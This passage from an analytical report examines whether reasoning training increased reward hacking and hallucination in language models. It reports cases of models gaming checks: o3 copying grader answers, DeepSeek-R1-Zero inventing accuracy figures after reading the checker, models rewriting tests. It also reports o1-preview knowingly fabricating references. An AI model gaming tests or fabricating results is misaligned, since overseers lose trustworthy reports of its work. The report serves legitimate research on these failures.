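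In another study, effort mattered far more. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles in which they must find a rule that explains why some trains head east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker confirms only that the answer gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't.

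GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts of this kind at low effort, 32 at medium effort, and 84 at high effort. A tester's conclusion about whether reasoning training did harm would therefore have depended on the effort setting. Every point in a behavior series should come from the same setting, or a change in a product's default effort could be mistaken for a change in the model.

Helff and colleagues also found shortcuts in GPT-5 and OLMo 3, which were trained on checkable rewards, but none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they classify as models without that training. GPT-4.5 is the most informative of these because it came out after o1 but still behaved like the other models without that training, as the two-series view predicts. But the models that took shortcuts were also better at the puzzles, and 458 of the 498 shortcuts in the study occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels.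 Differences in ability could therefore explain part of this contrast too.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that could run commands and edit files. Every task can be solved without cheating. In one task, the agent must search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers. During one run, o3 came across a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copied them. In another task, the agent must train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it checked only the format of the reported numbers, and made them up.

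The tasks come in a standard version and a hard one, with the same loopholes but more honest work.

| Developer | Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate, standard (%) | Exploit rate, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
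| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

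The study's central comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as V3. Every OpenAI reasoning model in the study also cheated far more often than GPT-4o.

Greater ability doesn't explain the overall pattern of cheating in the table. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the standard exploit rate is only about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and never cheated on the standard tasks, while R1-Zero cheated the most despite solving fewer tasks than most of the other reasoning models.

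The DeepSeek comparison has a different weakness. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without the fine-tuning that taught V3 to behave like an assistant, and part of the gap may come from that omission. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their entire post-training and calls the comparison observational. The finished R1, which also went through several rounds of other training, is closer to what a company would release. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared R1 with V3, they found that R1's exploit rate was 56% higher, far less than the 23-fold difference for R1-Zero. The two studies used different tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that R1-Zero is a poor guide to the size of the effect in finished products.

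### Rates that do not fit the sample sizes

The published numbers also have a problem. Thaman reports running each model on ten instances from each of four task families. Each instance has six steps, and each step counts as one observation, which makes 60 per family and 240 in total. Another 35 runs linked several steps into chains, bringing the total to 275. The paper's confidence intervals are consistent with that total.

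V3's reported exploit rates don't fit the sample size. One exploit in 60 steps is 1.7%, so no family can have a rate between zero and 1.7%, yet the paper gives V3 rates of 0.4%, 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.5% in the four families. One exploit would be 0.4% only if that family had about 250 observations. Including the chains doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because four rates above zero require at least four exploits, and four in 275 is 1.5%, more than double V3's reported overall rate of 0.6%.

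Thaman may have run more tests than the paper describes, or weighted the results in a way it doesn't explain. Thaman has promised to release the logs, which should settle the matter. Until then, the large gaps between models are more reliable than the exact rates. Suppose V3 cheated in four of 275 observations and R1-Zero in 38 of 275, or about 13.8%, which is close to its reported rate. The difference would still be very unlikely to be due to chance, but R1-Zero's rate would be about 10 times V3's instead of 23 times.

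Small rates are also uncertain because Thaman's software, which labels a run as cheating by applying fixed rules to its log, may miss some exploits. Thaman read 50 runs that the software had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain them. Eight of the 13 models have standard exploit rates below that.

### Was Claude Sonnet 4.5 a reasoning model?

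Thaman also compares models within each of the four companies, and in all four the more reasoning-oriented model had the higher exploit rate. If the sorting were unrelated to exploit rates, this would happen one time in 16.

The sorting was probably not independent in Anthropic's case. Thaman calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 "production-aligned", meaning that reinforcement learning was only one part of a wider process aimed at safety and helpfulness, and treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the more reasoning-focused model. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes Sonnet 4.5 as a hybrid reasoning model, and 3.7 is one too. Outsiders cannot see how much of either model's training was for reasoning, so they risk calling a model "production-aligned" because it doesn't cheat and then using that label to explain why it doesn't.

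A fairer comparison would be between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor from before Anthropic's reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. The exploit rate rises from 0.6% in the older model to 3.9% in the newer one, which matches the pattern at the other companies. But the two Claude 4.5 models then also count as reasoning models, and their exploit rates are zero, so a model can have reasoning training and still rarely cheat on this benchmark. Either Anthropic changed the reasoning training or another part of training counteracted its effect.

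The evidence shows that the two models rarely cheat, but not that they never do. Finding no exploits in 275 observations is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and both models occasionally cheated on the hard tasks. The increase on those tasks is not statistically significant for either model alone, although the rate rose for all 13 models. These results don't establish whether other tests of models released after o3 also show a fall.

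### Models too weak to cheat

A model can fail at a task so completely that it never has the chance to cheat. Its exploit rate is then zero, the same as a perfectly honest model's. This affects nearly every comparison between older and newer models, since the newer ones are usually more capable.

One solution is to report cheating as a share of only the programs that passed the tests the model could see. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) do this for one of their evaluations in *Countdown-Code*. They argue that failed attempts provide no evidence of how a model gets its rewards.

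The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an older model passes 10 of 100 attempts, two of them by cheating, and a newer one passes 80, eight of them by cheating. The exploit rate rises from 2% to 8% of all attempts but falls from 20% to 10% of passes. A company can use the first figure to estimate how much cheating to expect in its work. The second is closer to a measure of how inclined a model is to cheat, though it also depends on ability, because a model that can solve most problems honestly has less to gain from a loophole.

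Çağatan and Zhao (2026) encountered this problem in small games in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In one game, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction. It can also collect points by moving back and forth over one arrow. They recorded both the visible score and a hidden score that reflects what the designer wanted.

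Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got a hidden score of 48.4, near the maximum. The Instruct version of the same model, which answers without a long chain of thought, got −9.1. This gap is the opposite of what the sibling pairs would suggest. But a low hidden score is evidence of reward hacking only when the visible score is high, and the Instruct model's visible score was −19.9. It wasn't gaming the points very successfully either, and seems mostly to have played badly.

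Greater ability can also reduce a model's need to cheat. In Thaman's hard tasks, an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose even though the loopholes stayed the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually started writing code for specific tests after its honest attempts had failed, and a more capable model would fail less often. But greater ability also helps a model find and use loopholes, so the net effect on cheating depends on how hard the test is.

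The gap between o3 and GPT-4o shrinks or grows with task difficulty depending on how it is measured. On the standard tasks, o3's exploit rate is about 13 times GPT-4o's, and on the hard ones it is only about five times as high, but the difference widens from 10.9 to 15.5 percentage points. The table therefore supports either measure as an answer to how much reasoning training increased cheating at OpenAI.

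### Training the same model in different ways

The best way to establish a cause is to train copies of one model differently and compare them, as Helff and colleagues did with their train puzzles. They trained two copies of a base model with OLMo 3's reinforcement learning pipeline. One copy earned its rewards from the checker that accepts a list of names, and the other from the checker that renames the trains. The first copy began taking shortcuts partway through training and took more and more of them, while the second took almost none.

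Both copies had reasoning training, but only one learned to cheat, because its check was flawed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, using models with 4 billion parameters. Models trained against a flawed checker earned less true reward than a control trained on exact rewards. This happened in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

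Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on their games. Before training, all four scored near the minimum and showed no gap between visible and hidden scores. In the boat game, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over one arrow, ending with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. In a game where the two scores were identical, these two models learned to play better. Çağatan and Zhao also tried prompts that encouraged exploration and a method that assigned credit to individual moves, but the models still ended up using the exploit.

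These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flawed reward, but *Countdown-Code* shows that it doesn't always do so. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on this flawed reward. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

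The researchers then fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, but that was enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, now cheated in 96% of its attempts. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, it almost never cheated and solved more problems honestly than under any other condition they tried.

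The examples also taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

This happens because reinforcement learning makes rewarded attempts more likely, so it can only strengthen a cheat that the model has already tried. A cheat that occurs in one attempt in a million would appear about five times in a run as long as R1-Zero's, which had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts. In a small experiment with 500 steps of 256 attempts, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of appearing at all. If 1.2% of attempts cheat from the start, about three attempts in each step of the small experiment will be cheats.

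Small experiments may therefore understate the danger of large-scale training. Cheating can also enter a new model through its fine-tuning data. Developers often fine-tune on the output of older models, as the OLMo team did, and a filter that keeps whatever passes the test will also keep successful cheats. These contaminated examples could raise the exploit rate from one release to the next even if the reinforcement learning stays the same.

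Cheating learned on one task can carry over to another. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, after both stages of training. Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 3% for the original model. It did so by writing the expected answers into its code, a different loophole from the one available in training. Reasoning training would affect a behavior series mainly through this kind of transfer, because the test tasks in a series are rarely the ones a developer trained on.

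Checkable rewards can also work well when the test is flawed. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same arithmetic task and a set of demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. Models trained to imitate the demonstrations cheated little but barely improved at the task. Models trained on both the checkable reward and a reward learned from the demonstrations improved almost as much as models trained on exact rewards, and they also cheated very little.

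This evidence supports a causal effect of reasoning training, but not the constant effect that the trend equation assumes. The variable D records only whether a model had reasoning training, so it would be 1 for both of Helff and colleagues' models, and the coefficient d would average a model that learned to cheat with one that didn't. A better variable would record how many of the training checks had flaws that the model could find, but companies seldom publish this. If a company repairs its checks or cleans its examples, its next release could cheat less even after more reasoning training. An estimate of d from o1 and o3 may mostly reflect how easy OpenAI's checks were to exploit at the time, and there is little reason to expect the same number from a model trained on better checks.

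## Did reasoning training raise hallucination rates?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and reported that it hallucinated about twice as often as o1 in tests. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* presented this as a break from the earlier pattern, in which each new model hallucinated slightly less than the one before. If reasoning training caused the increase, the effect did not appear immediately, since OpenAI's first reasoning model, released seven months earlier, hallucinated less than GPT-4o.

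### PersonQA and SimpleQA from GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI's system cards give results for two tests of factual recall. PersonQA covers facts about people, and SimpleQA has more than 4,000 short questions on many subjects. The table's figures for the first three models come from the o1 card. The GPT-4.5 figures come from its own card and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), and the o3 figures come from the card that OpenAI (2025) published for o3 and o4-mini.

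| Model | Reasoning training | PersonQA right (%) | PersonQA hallucinated (%) | SimpleQA right (%) | SimpleQA hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 50 | 30 | 38 | 61 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 55 | 23 | 42 | 44 |
| o1 | Yes | 55 | 20 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 78 | 19 | 63 | 37 |
| o3 | Yes | 59 | 33 | 49 | 51 |

These appear to be percentages of all questions, because o1's right and wrong answers on PersonQA add up to only 75%. The model presumably declined to answer the rest. The cards describe both tests as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but right and wrong answers would then add up to 100%.

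With o1-preview, the first reasoning model, the hallucination rate fell by 7 percentage points on PersonQA and 17 on SimpleQA. A forecaster who switched on D at that release would have estimated a downward level shift. SimpleQA may exaggerate the drop because its creators chose questions that GPT-4 had gotten wrong, according to *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). But the rate also fell on PersonQA. GPT-4.5 then reached the lowest rate on both tests without any reasoning training, which fits OpenAI's view that larger-scale pretraining reduces hallucination by giving a model more knowledge.

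Hallucination rates rose with o3, which scored 14 points higher than GPT-4.5 on both PersonQA and SimpleQA. Its rate was also higher than that of o1, its predecessor among the reasoning models, by 13 points on PersonQA and 7 points on SimpleQA. Compared with GPT-4o, o3's rate was slightly higher on PersonQA but 10 points lower on SimpleQA.

OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. The results fit this explanation, but most of the extra claims were wrong. o3 answered 92 of every 100 PersonQA questions, 17 more than o1, and gave 4 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it answered 9 more questions per 100 than o1, with 2 more right and 7 more wrong. OpenAI did not know why o3 answered more often and wrote that the cause needed more research.

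Whether o3 is better than o1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, o3 scores 59 on PersonQA and o1 scores 55. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, o1 scores 35 and o3 scores 26. GPT-4o scores below both reasoning models under either rule, with 50 points under the first and 20 under the second.

### Three ways to calculate a hallucination rate

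The hallucination rate for the same set of answers depends on the denominator. Suppose o1 and GPT-4.5 are each asked 100 PersonQA questions and perform as in the table. o1 gets 55 right, gets 20 wrong, and leaves 25 unanswered. GPT-4.5 gets 78 right, gets 19 wrong, and leaves 3 unanswered.

The two models made false claims on almost the same share of all questions, 20% for o1 and 19% for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 did far worse when counting only the questions each model did not answer correctly. It made a false claim on 19 of 22 (86%), compared with 20 of 45 (44%) for o1.

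A company can use the first rate to estimate how many false statements to expect from a given workload. The second is closer to a measure of bluffing, since it describes what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. A person reading an answer may want a third rate, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is 27% for o1 and 20% for GPT-4.5.

| Model | False claims as % of all questions | As % of answers given | As % of questions not answered correctly |
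|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 38 | 60 |
| o1-preview | 23 | 29 | 51 |
| o1 | 20 | 27 | 44 |
| GPT-4.5 | 19 | 20 | 86 |
| o3 | 33 | 36 | 80 |

The timing of the rise depends on the column. In the first two, the rate falls through GPT-4.5 and jumps at o3. In the last, it jumps one release earlier, at GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, so reasoning training can't be the only cause of bluffing. o3 does best in the middle column, where it is wrong slightly less often than GPT-4o on the questions it answers.

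On SimpleQA, the bluffing measure is 98% for GPT-4o, 76% for o1-preview, 83% for o1, 99% for GPT-4.5 and 100% for o3. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 almost never declined to answer. The exceptions were the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, which sometimes did, so o3 looks like a return to the earlier behavior.

### The smaller models

OpenAI released o4-mini on the same day as o3, and it hallucinated on 48% of PersonQA questions. It is a smaller model, and smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more, so the fair comparison is with other small models. Adding it to the main series would make the rise look much steeper. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card also lists separate successors for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) includes another small model for comparison.

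| Model | Reasoning training | PersonQA right (%) | PersonQA hallucinated (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 28 | 52 | 20 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 20 | 27 | 53 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 22 | 15 | 63 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 36 | 48 | 16 |

o4-mini's small size doesn't fully explain its hallucination rate. o3-mini had less factual knowledge but hallucinated less than a third as often, because it left most questions unanswered. The first small reasoning models hallucinated much less than GPT-4o-mini, but with o4-mini, released in April 2025, the rate rose most of the way back to GPT-4o-mini's. The main series followed a similar pattern.

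Two models of different sizes, released on the same day, changed in the same way, which suggests that OpenAI had changed something in their shared training. One candidate is tool use, since OpenAI gave both models web search and other tools. A model that can usually look up facts has less need to decline questions, and it might keep answering them when testers remove the search tool. This explanation is speculative, and the small models' SimpleQA results don't support it, since o3-mini already hallucinated on 80% of questions, compared with 79% for o4-mini.

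### Conflicting numbers in the record

The o3 scores above come from tests without web browsing. OpenAI's later *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that o3 with browsing hallucinated on 2.4% of PersonQA questions and 4.6% of SimpleQA questions. Browsing made far more difference than any change of model in the series, so the 33% rate is a poor estimate for o3 with search.

An early version of o3 powered deep research, a web-browsing product for which OpenAI reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 13% in February 2025. A forecaster who took this as the first o3 result would have seen hallucination rates continue to fall. OpenAI added that even 13% overstated the true rate, because some of the reference answers were out of date. For example, the model could correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the answer key did. A fixed test can therefore become less accurate as the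 world changes, and a model with newer information may get a worse score for correct answers.

The published results for o1 also differ. Its hallucination rate on PersonQA is 20% in its own card and 16% in the o3 card, where OpenAI explains that comparison scores come from the latest version of each model and may differ slightly from those at launch. For o1 the difference was more than slight, since accuracy also fell from 55% to 47% and the later version answered about 63 questions in 100 instead of 75. o3's rate is about 2.1 times the later version's but only 1.65 times the original's, so the press reports that the rate had doubled depended on which version of o1 OpenAI used.

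Using launch scores for every model avoids part of this problem, but some versions have no separate launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists SimpleQA hallucination rates of 49% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 52% for the October 2025 version.

A bigger discrepancy affects GPT-4o, the "before" model. In the copy of the GPT-4.5 card dated 27 February 2025, OpenAI gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 52% on PersonQA. The deep research card, published two days before the GPT-4.5 card, has the usual 50% and 30%. The o1 card lists 28% and 52% for GPT-4o-mini, so OpenAI most likely copied the wrong column.

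OpenAI also seems to have fixed the mistake, since Techzine, writing after o3's release, cites the GPT-4.5 card for a GPT-4o rate of 30%. But *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, had already repeated the wrong figure of 52%. The error changes the direction of the trend, because o3's rate of 33% is slightly worse than 30% but much better than 52%.

OpenAI has also edited the o3 card. When Willison (2025) copied its hallucination table on 21 April, five days after the release, the table had only PersonQA results, so OpenAI must have added SimpleQA later. The current web version is dated 1 March 2024, so anyone who collected release dates from it automatically would place o3 before GPT-4o.

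### Sibling pairs that point in different directions

Sibling pairs isolate reasoning training better than OpenAI's releases do. Two studies from May 2025 tested such pairs, and they came to different conclusions.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tested six pairs of models on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA is a similar benchmark in Chinese. On both, a language model judges whether each answer is truthful. On HaluEval, the model under test has to pick the correct answer to a question from two candidates. On all three benchmarks, Li and Ng found more hallucination after reasoning training. For example, DeepSeek's hallucination rate rose between V3 and R1 from 47% to 55% on TruthfulQA, from 41% to 49% on HalluQA and from 29% to 48% on HaluEval.

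Only two of the six pairs, however, involve reinforcement learning (V3 with R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B). In the other four, the "reasoning" model is a smaller Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought, a process called distillation. Some of these models changed a lot. Llama 3.1 8B gave truthful answers to 26% of the TruthfulQA questions before distillation and 9% after it. But these models learned by imitating R1, so their results don't show the effect of rewards for checkable answers.

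Some of the HaluEval scores are also hard to believe. Random guessing would be right half the time, yet the distilled Qwen 7B model was right only 12% of the time and QwQ-32B only 30%, which is too far below chance to be explained by ignorance alone. Perhaps the scoring counted responses without a usable verdict as errors. If so, part of the increase in measured hallucination reflects trouble with the answer format rather than false beliefs.

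Li and Ng also tested GPT-4o and o1, though not as one of their six pairs. o1 did better on all three benchmarks, by 3 to 8 points, which is consistent with the decline in hallucination rates in OpenAI's own results.

Yao and colleagues grouped reasoning models by training recipe. They compared each model with a related one that didn't reason at length, measuring accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and easier set of factual questions.

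| Training recipe | Pairs | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chains of thought, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Rose in all four, by 0.6 to 4.7 points | Rose in all four, by 2.2 to 4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Fell in two, rose in one | Fell in all three, by 5.6 to 29.9 points |
| Fine-tuning on chains of thought only | 5 | Fell in four, rose in one | Fell in three, rose in two |

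DeepSeek used the first recipe for R1, and Yao and colleagues describe it as standard for companies' flagship models. Models trained only by reinforcement learning, like R1-Zero, are mostly experiments, and the effect on their hallucination rates is in the opposite direction from the effect in finished products.

At least two of the four pairs that improved don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. One compares Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Both modes have had the same training, so the result shows the effect of thinking before answering, not of the training. Another uses an ordinary chatbot for comparison because the developer never released the base model. Yao and colleagues did not train any models and acknowledge that the ones they tested differ in data and training length.

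A more serious limitation is that Yao and colleagues measured accuracy and treated a drop in it as more hallucination. OpenAI's results show that this can be misleading. Between o1 and o3, SimpleQA accuracy rose by 2 points and the hallucination rate rose by 7, because o3 stopped declining to answer questions. By their measure, o3 would count as an improvement. R1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 4.7 points higher than V3's, but R1 could still have hallucinated more if V3 had declined to answer enough of the questions that R1 got wrong.

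The opposite mistake is to count a missing answer as a false one. One of the paper's examples of hallucination comes from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement learning. When asked for a line of dialogue from a television series, it repeated an invented quotation in its reasoning and never gave a final answer. That lowers accuracy, but a user who sees only final answers wouldn't have received a false one. According to a language model that Yao and colleagues used as a judge, such loops occurred in 18% of this model's wrong SimpleQA outputs, compared with 6% for a model trained with the full recipe.

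Yao and colleagues also tested whether a model's consistency predicted its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives the same answer eight times out of ten, it is right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in a pair trained with the full recipe, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in a pair trained by reinforcement learning alone. A model with a large gap has a poorer basis for deciding when to say it doesn't know.

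The two studies' results differ for DeepSeek's models. R1 did better than V3 on both factual quizzes but worse on Li and Ng's three benchmarks. Both results can be right, because recalling an obscure date and rejecting a popular myth are different tasks. Reasoning at length could help with one and hurt the other, so a forecaster needs a separate data series for each.

### Rewarded guessing and lost abstention

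If reasoning training rewards right answers and gives nothing for "I don't know", it should encourage guessing, as Kalai and colleagues suggest in their analysis of test scores. o3's behavior fits that prediction well. But o1 also had reasoning training, and it declined more questions than GPT-4o did. The incentive can't be the whole explanation unless something else in o1's training counteracted it, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether anything did.

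Abstention also varied between reasoning models on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right choice is "unknown". GPT-4o chose "unknown" on 97% of these questions, and o1-preview on only 63%. Three months later o1 was back at 96%, and o3 scored 94%, though both models also had reasoning training.

These results also suggest that abstention is not a single trait. o1-preview tended not to choose "unknown" on BBQ, but it left 14% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o. o3 was good at recognizing when a text lacked the answer, but when it couldn't recall an answer from memory, it almost never said so.

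Some hallucinations are more like deliberate fabrication than bad guesses. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the chains of thought behind about 100,000 responses from o1-preview. GPT-4o flagged 43 in which o1-preview made something up and its reasoning indicated that it was doing so. This mostly happened when the prompt asked for articles, books or websites that o1-preview couldn't look up. These cases were 0.04% of responses, so they explain very little of the hallucination rates on PersonQA. GPT-4o may have missed some, though, because it was only 92% accurate in OpenAI's validation test.

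Li and Ng argue mathematically that rewarding only the final answer could produce hallucinations. When the model's probability p of answering a question correctly is small, nearly every attempt gets no reward, and a rare success causes a sudden large update. The learning signal typically varies by √((1 − p)/p) times its average size. This factor is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is erratic. The model also has to try varied answers to find one that is rewarded, and many of them will be false. If it always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt gets zero reward, so training does not correct the error.

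The last of these arguments is sound, but it only explains how a false belief survives training, so the first two are more relevant to an increase in hallucination. However, Li and Ng derive those two from a simplified model of training and don't show that either caused the differences between their pairs.

### Memorizing false statements from rewarded reasoning

A different mechanism has more direct experimental support. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examined reasoning training on factual questions. The reward depends on the final answer, but the update makes the entire chain of thought more likely. If a model considers the idea that Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects it and then answers correctly, the training reinforces the false sentence along with everything else.

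The researchers trained four open Qwen models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and two open Olmo models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. QuALITY asks about articles and stories, which the researchers first taught to the models through additional pretraining. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in chains of thought that had led to right answers, and made each one an option in a four-option multiple-choice question. They then measured how often the model picked the false statement before and after the update that rewarded the chain of thought containing it.

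On average, the models picked these statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the update. They picked unrewarded false statements that they had made about questions outside the training set only 0.17 points more often. This comparison makes it unlikely that the models had simply become more confident about everything.

False statements stuck about as much whether or not the model had retracted them later in its reasoning. Statements from harder questions, which the models seldom answered correctly, stuck more. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this happens because training grades each attempt relative to its group, as in the DeepSeek method described earlier. In a group of 16, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 0.58 if 12 are correct, but a lone correct attempt gets 3.87. The update therefore reinforces every sentence in the lone correct attempt almost seven times as strongly,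 including any false ones.

The same experiment also gave evidence that the models became less likely to abstain. When the researchers replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", which was now the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the update than before. The researchers found no consistent decline for the false statements that had never been rewarded.

The effect also lasted through a second pass over the training data. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, as many developers do, reduced the effect by only about half a point on the QuALITY questions.

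These results show that reasoning training can teach falsehoods, but they don't measure how much this adds to the hallucination rate of a released model. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that picking a false statement from four options is different from volunteering it in a conversation. The training also used factual questions, and rewarding only mathematics and code would give a model fewer chances to invent facts about the world. The models' overall test scores rose, so they were learning more true answers while memorizing some false statements. Similarly, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the cause was the same.

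### Rewarding accurate reasoning

If the reward is the problem, changing it should help, and Li and Ng tested this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions paired with Wikipedia passages. A program checked each sentence of the model's reasoning against the passages. The training update made sentences that contradicted the passages less likely, even when the final answer was right.

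The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38% to 58%, and HaluEval accuracy rose from 48% to 83%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 36% to 76%, so the model became more truthful without losing reasoning ability. The method also did better on HaluEval than ordinary training on the same questions, so the extra factual data can't account for all of the improvement there.

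The switch D would not distinguish between these two kinds of reward, so its estimated effect on hallucination could be positive or negative depending on which models were in the sample.

Checking every sentence takes a lot of work, though, and it only works where there is reliable evidence to check against. It is also unclear whether to penalize a false idea that the model considers and then rejects. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorize retracted statements about as strongly as others, which suggests penalizing them. But they warn that this might discourage models from trying out ideas and abandoning the bad ones, which is much of what makes long reasoning useful in mathematics.

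## Did the change last in later models?

Hallucination and reward hacking rose around the time of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the rates fell back in later models, the rises were temporary. Developers kept using reasoning training after o3, so a fall would also mean that this training alone does not determine the rates.

### Hallucination from o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI replaced o3 and o4-mini with GPT-5 in August 2025, less than four months after releasing them. GPT-5 included a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, and a smaller one called gpt-5-thinking-mini, the successor to o4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the four models on SimpleQA without web access.

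| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

OpenAI tested a newer version of o3 here, which explains why its hallucination rate is 46% and not the 51% in the o3 card.

The difference is largest between the small models, o4-mini and its successor. Kalai and colleagues cite them because o4-mini would lead, by 24% to 22%, on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 and its successor −4. The successor does better on this measure because it declined to answer over half of the questions, not because it got more of them right. It also hallucinated less than o3-mini, which had a rate of 80% on SimpleQA even before the rise of April 2025.

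The larger model, gpt-5-thinking, improved much less. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 89% of the time, compared with 100% for o3 and 83% for o1. It therefore reversed only part of the increase from o1 to o3.

The improvement was far greater on long answers. OpenAI tested the models on questions from LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about specific things or broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. It used o3 with a web browser to split each response into claims and check them. gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, whether or not the models could browse while answering. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing on, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. That figure is uncertain because the automated grader used for these prompts agreed with human checkers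 on only 75% of claims.

One possible reason for the contrast is that a model writing a biography can leave out doubtful facts. Each SimpleQA question is about one particular fact, so the model has to give that fact or decline to answer.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly to reduce hallucination, and the results are hard to reconcile with a permanent rise in hallucination at o3. They don't show that hallucination returned to its earlier trend, because OpenAI gives no o1 scores on the long-answer tests. The fall could also be a second level shift, this time downward.

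### Smaller gains in 2026

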